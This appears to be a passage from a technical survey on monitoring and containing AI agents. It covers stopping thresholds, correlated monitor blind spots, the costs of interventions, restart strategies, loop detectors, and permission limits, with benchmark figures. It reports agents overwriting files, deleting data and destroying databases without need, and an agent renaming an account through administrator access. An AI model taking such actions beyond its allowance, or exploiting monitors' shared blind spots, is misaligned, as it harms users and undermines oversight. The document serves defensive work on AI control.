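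A stopping threshold that works on one set of tasks can fail on another. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small monitor that assesses a coding run at steps 5, 8, 11 and so on, reading the last three steps each time. With the same agent and threshold, it stopped 1.0% of runs that would have succeeded on one benchmark and 27.8% on another. The paper suggests that this is partly because longer runs get more checks. But the median successful run took 13 steps on the first benchmark and 16 on the second, a difference of one check, so the monitor must also have given successful runs on the second benchmark higher risk scores. A developer should set the threshold using successful runs of the same kind as those it will monitor.

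### Errors that both the agent and the monitor miss

Adding up flags works only if each flag adds new evidence. A monitor that misunderstands a task may flag every step for the same wrong reason, so five flags may reflect a single misunderstanding. Misses can share a cause too. A monitor with an independent 30% chance of catching each error misses five in a row 17% of the time, but one that can't recognize the kind of error the agent is making misses all five every time.

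This is a particular danger when the monitor resembles the agent. Liang and colleagues had models judge runs by agents of the same family. In all four combinations of agent and benchmark, the agent's own model was the worst, or tied for worst, of three judges at ranking the runs. A shared blind spot could explain this, but so could the fact that the agent's model was less capable than some of the others. As with voting, using a different model helps little if both read the same false summary. It is safer to give the monitor separate evidence, such as test results or the staff directory in the renaming run.

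### When an interruption helps

An accurate monitor can still do harm. Let p be the share of runs that would fail without it, r the share of those that the intervention saves, and d the share of successful runs that it spoils. As Vasudev and colleagues show, success changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d

so the intervention helps only if p is greater than d/(r + d). This is the same trade-off as in self-correction.

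The monitor predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.94. When it raised an alarm, the harness either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On factual questions, these interventions lowered MiniMax-M2.1's success rate from 64% to 38.5% even under the best settings, while GLM-4.7's stayed about the same under the mildest settings. Most of the harm seems to come from the interruption itself. Qwen-3-8B succeeded 57% of the time without interruptions, 51% with the monitor, and 49% when interrupted equally often at random steps. Nearly all the harm came from interruptions during the first two steps.

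Intervention helped on household tasks that Qwen-3-8B almost always failed. In a 50-task trial, it rescued about 12% of runs that would have failed (r) and ruined about 56% of runs that would have succeeded (d), so it should help if more than 82% of runs fail. The actual failure rate was 89%, and on the full set of tasks intervention raised the success rate from 5.8% to as much as 8.6%. The estimate of d is uncertain because the trial contained few successful runs, but a test this small is easy to run and could have prevented the large losses elsewhere.

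Similarly, Liang and colleagues calculate that stopping runs for good lowers the cost per solved task only if the share of running costs saved exceeds the cost of monitoring, as a share of running costs, plus the share of successes lost. One large judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, cost $33.20 to monitor runs that cost $28.44 in total. The small monitor cost $0.44 for the same runs and lowered the cost per solved task by 4.5%. On the second benchmark, it lowered that cost by 24.2%, but it also stopped 27.8% of the runs that would have succeeded, leaving those users without a solved task.

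Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that monitors that judge runs early do little better than chance at telling good runs of a task from bad ones. In their test on one set of coding tasks with a fixed budget, stopping runs early helped only if the monitor's AUROC within a task reached 0.84 to 0.93. Across 17 models, it was 0.832 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Stopping runs early solved far fewer tasks than spending the budget first on tasks that another model had found easy. Liang and colleagues' savings are consistent with this, because their monitor could save money by abandoning hard tasks even if it couldn't tell a good attempt from a bad one.

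### Choosing a response

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the step | The fault was temporary and repeating the action is harmless | The action happens twice |
| Restart | The context or workspace contains errors | Good work is lost, and outside effects remain |
| Replan | The approach can't work | The new plan keeps the false belief behind the old one |
| Hand over to a person | The agent lacks a fact or permission, or the next action is hard to undo | The person is slow or gets a misleading account |
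| Stop | Further work is likely to cost more than it is worth | The run would have succeeded |

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, compared several responses on 100 coding tasks, with five runs of each. Their 0.6-billion-parameter monitor could not stop a run before step 20. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, they set the monitor to accept false alarms on a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, and it caught 68.3% of the runs that would have failed.

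| Response | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 66.6% |
| Advice from a stronger model during the run | 63.4% |
| Restart from nothing | 66.8% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 71.8% |

The advice came from a separate system. It also raised a weaker agent's success rate from 48.2% to 52.4%, so it isn't always harmful.

Their figures show that restarting from nothing achieved so little because it lost almost as many runs as it rescued. Out of every 100 runs, the monitor stopped about 23 that would have failed and 16 that would have succeeded. Restarting from nothing rescued about 4.6 of the first group but lost 4.4 of the second. Letting the new run inspect the old edits and choose whether to use them rescued 6.6 and lost only 1.4. This method used 44% more tokens than no intervention, compared with 18% more for restarting from nothing.

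A restart or rollback can't repair every fault. Wang, Wen and colleagues audited 95 failed runs and found that restoring the agent's own state to what it was before the fault would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. The response therefore has to address the cause. In the renaming run, a person or a program would have had to identify the false premise, restore the account's name and tell the agent how to find Alex.

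### Loop detectors and step limits in use

Simple limits are worthwhile because they require no understanding of the task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining several, including a limit on steps (typically 20 to 50), a budget, and a check for several steps without progress. But a low step limit can stop a run that is going well. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, error-free software runs took 20 to 121 steps, with a median of 33.5.

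A loop detector can act sooner than a step limit. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one that recognizes a repeated call within three repetitions and asks the user whether to allow it. The developers added it after agents kept trying to read files that did not exist and step limits did not catch this in time. *RADAgent* (2026) describes a system for analyzing DNA sequencing data that tells its model to write a summary when the model repeats a call. The detector fired 14 times in six sessions. It ended the loop 12 times, and the limit on calls ended it the other two times.

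Blocking a repeated call doesn't necessarily change the agent's behavior. When Chen, Singh and colleagues refused repeated calls and returned the earlier result, Qwen3-8B still tried to repeat a call in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the block.

Limits also have to cover the right loop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 loops without an effective limit, in 47 projects. In one case, the program kept calling the model as long as the model requested another web search, and each search made the context longer. Common agent frameworks provide limits, but developers left them out, set them badly or put them outside the code that repeats. The scan looked for flaws in code, not incidents, so it can't show how often these loops run out of control.

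### Limits on irreversible actions

Limiting what the agent can do reduces the harm from errors that the monitor detects late or misses. In the three-state model described earlier, a contaminated run has a 5% chance of irreversible failure at each step. If the agent doesn't recover by itself, 97% of contaminated runs fail irreversibly before a monitor that needs 70 steps detects the problem, compared with 26% for a monitor that needs six. Limits that cut the risk per step to 0.5% reduce these figures to 30% with the slow monitor and 3% with the fast one.

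A firm cap on an agent's actions limits the damage those actions can do, even if monitoring misses the errors. If an agent can make at most five payments of $100 without approval, its unapproved payments can't total more than $500, however long a burst of errors lasts.

Such limits work better as permissions than as lists of forbidden commands. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their runs, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77% of them. Human annotators had labeled 54% of them as correct steps, so a monitor trained on those labels could miss them too. If an agent's account has no right to delete the data, the agent can't delete it, however it phrases the command. In the renaming run, the agent could not have changed names on the user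 administration page if it had been given an ordinary chat account instead of an administrator's.

The harness can delay actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message. If the delay is longer than the time the monitor usually needs to detect a burst, the harness can cancel most of the messages the agent wrote during the burst. Delays slow the agent, so it makes sense to delay only actions that could do serious harm.
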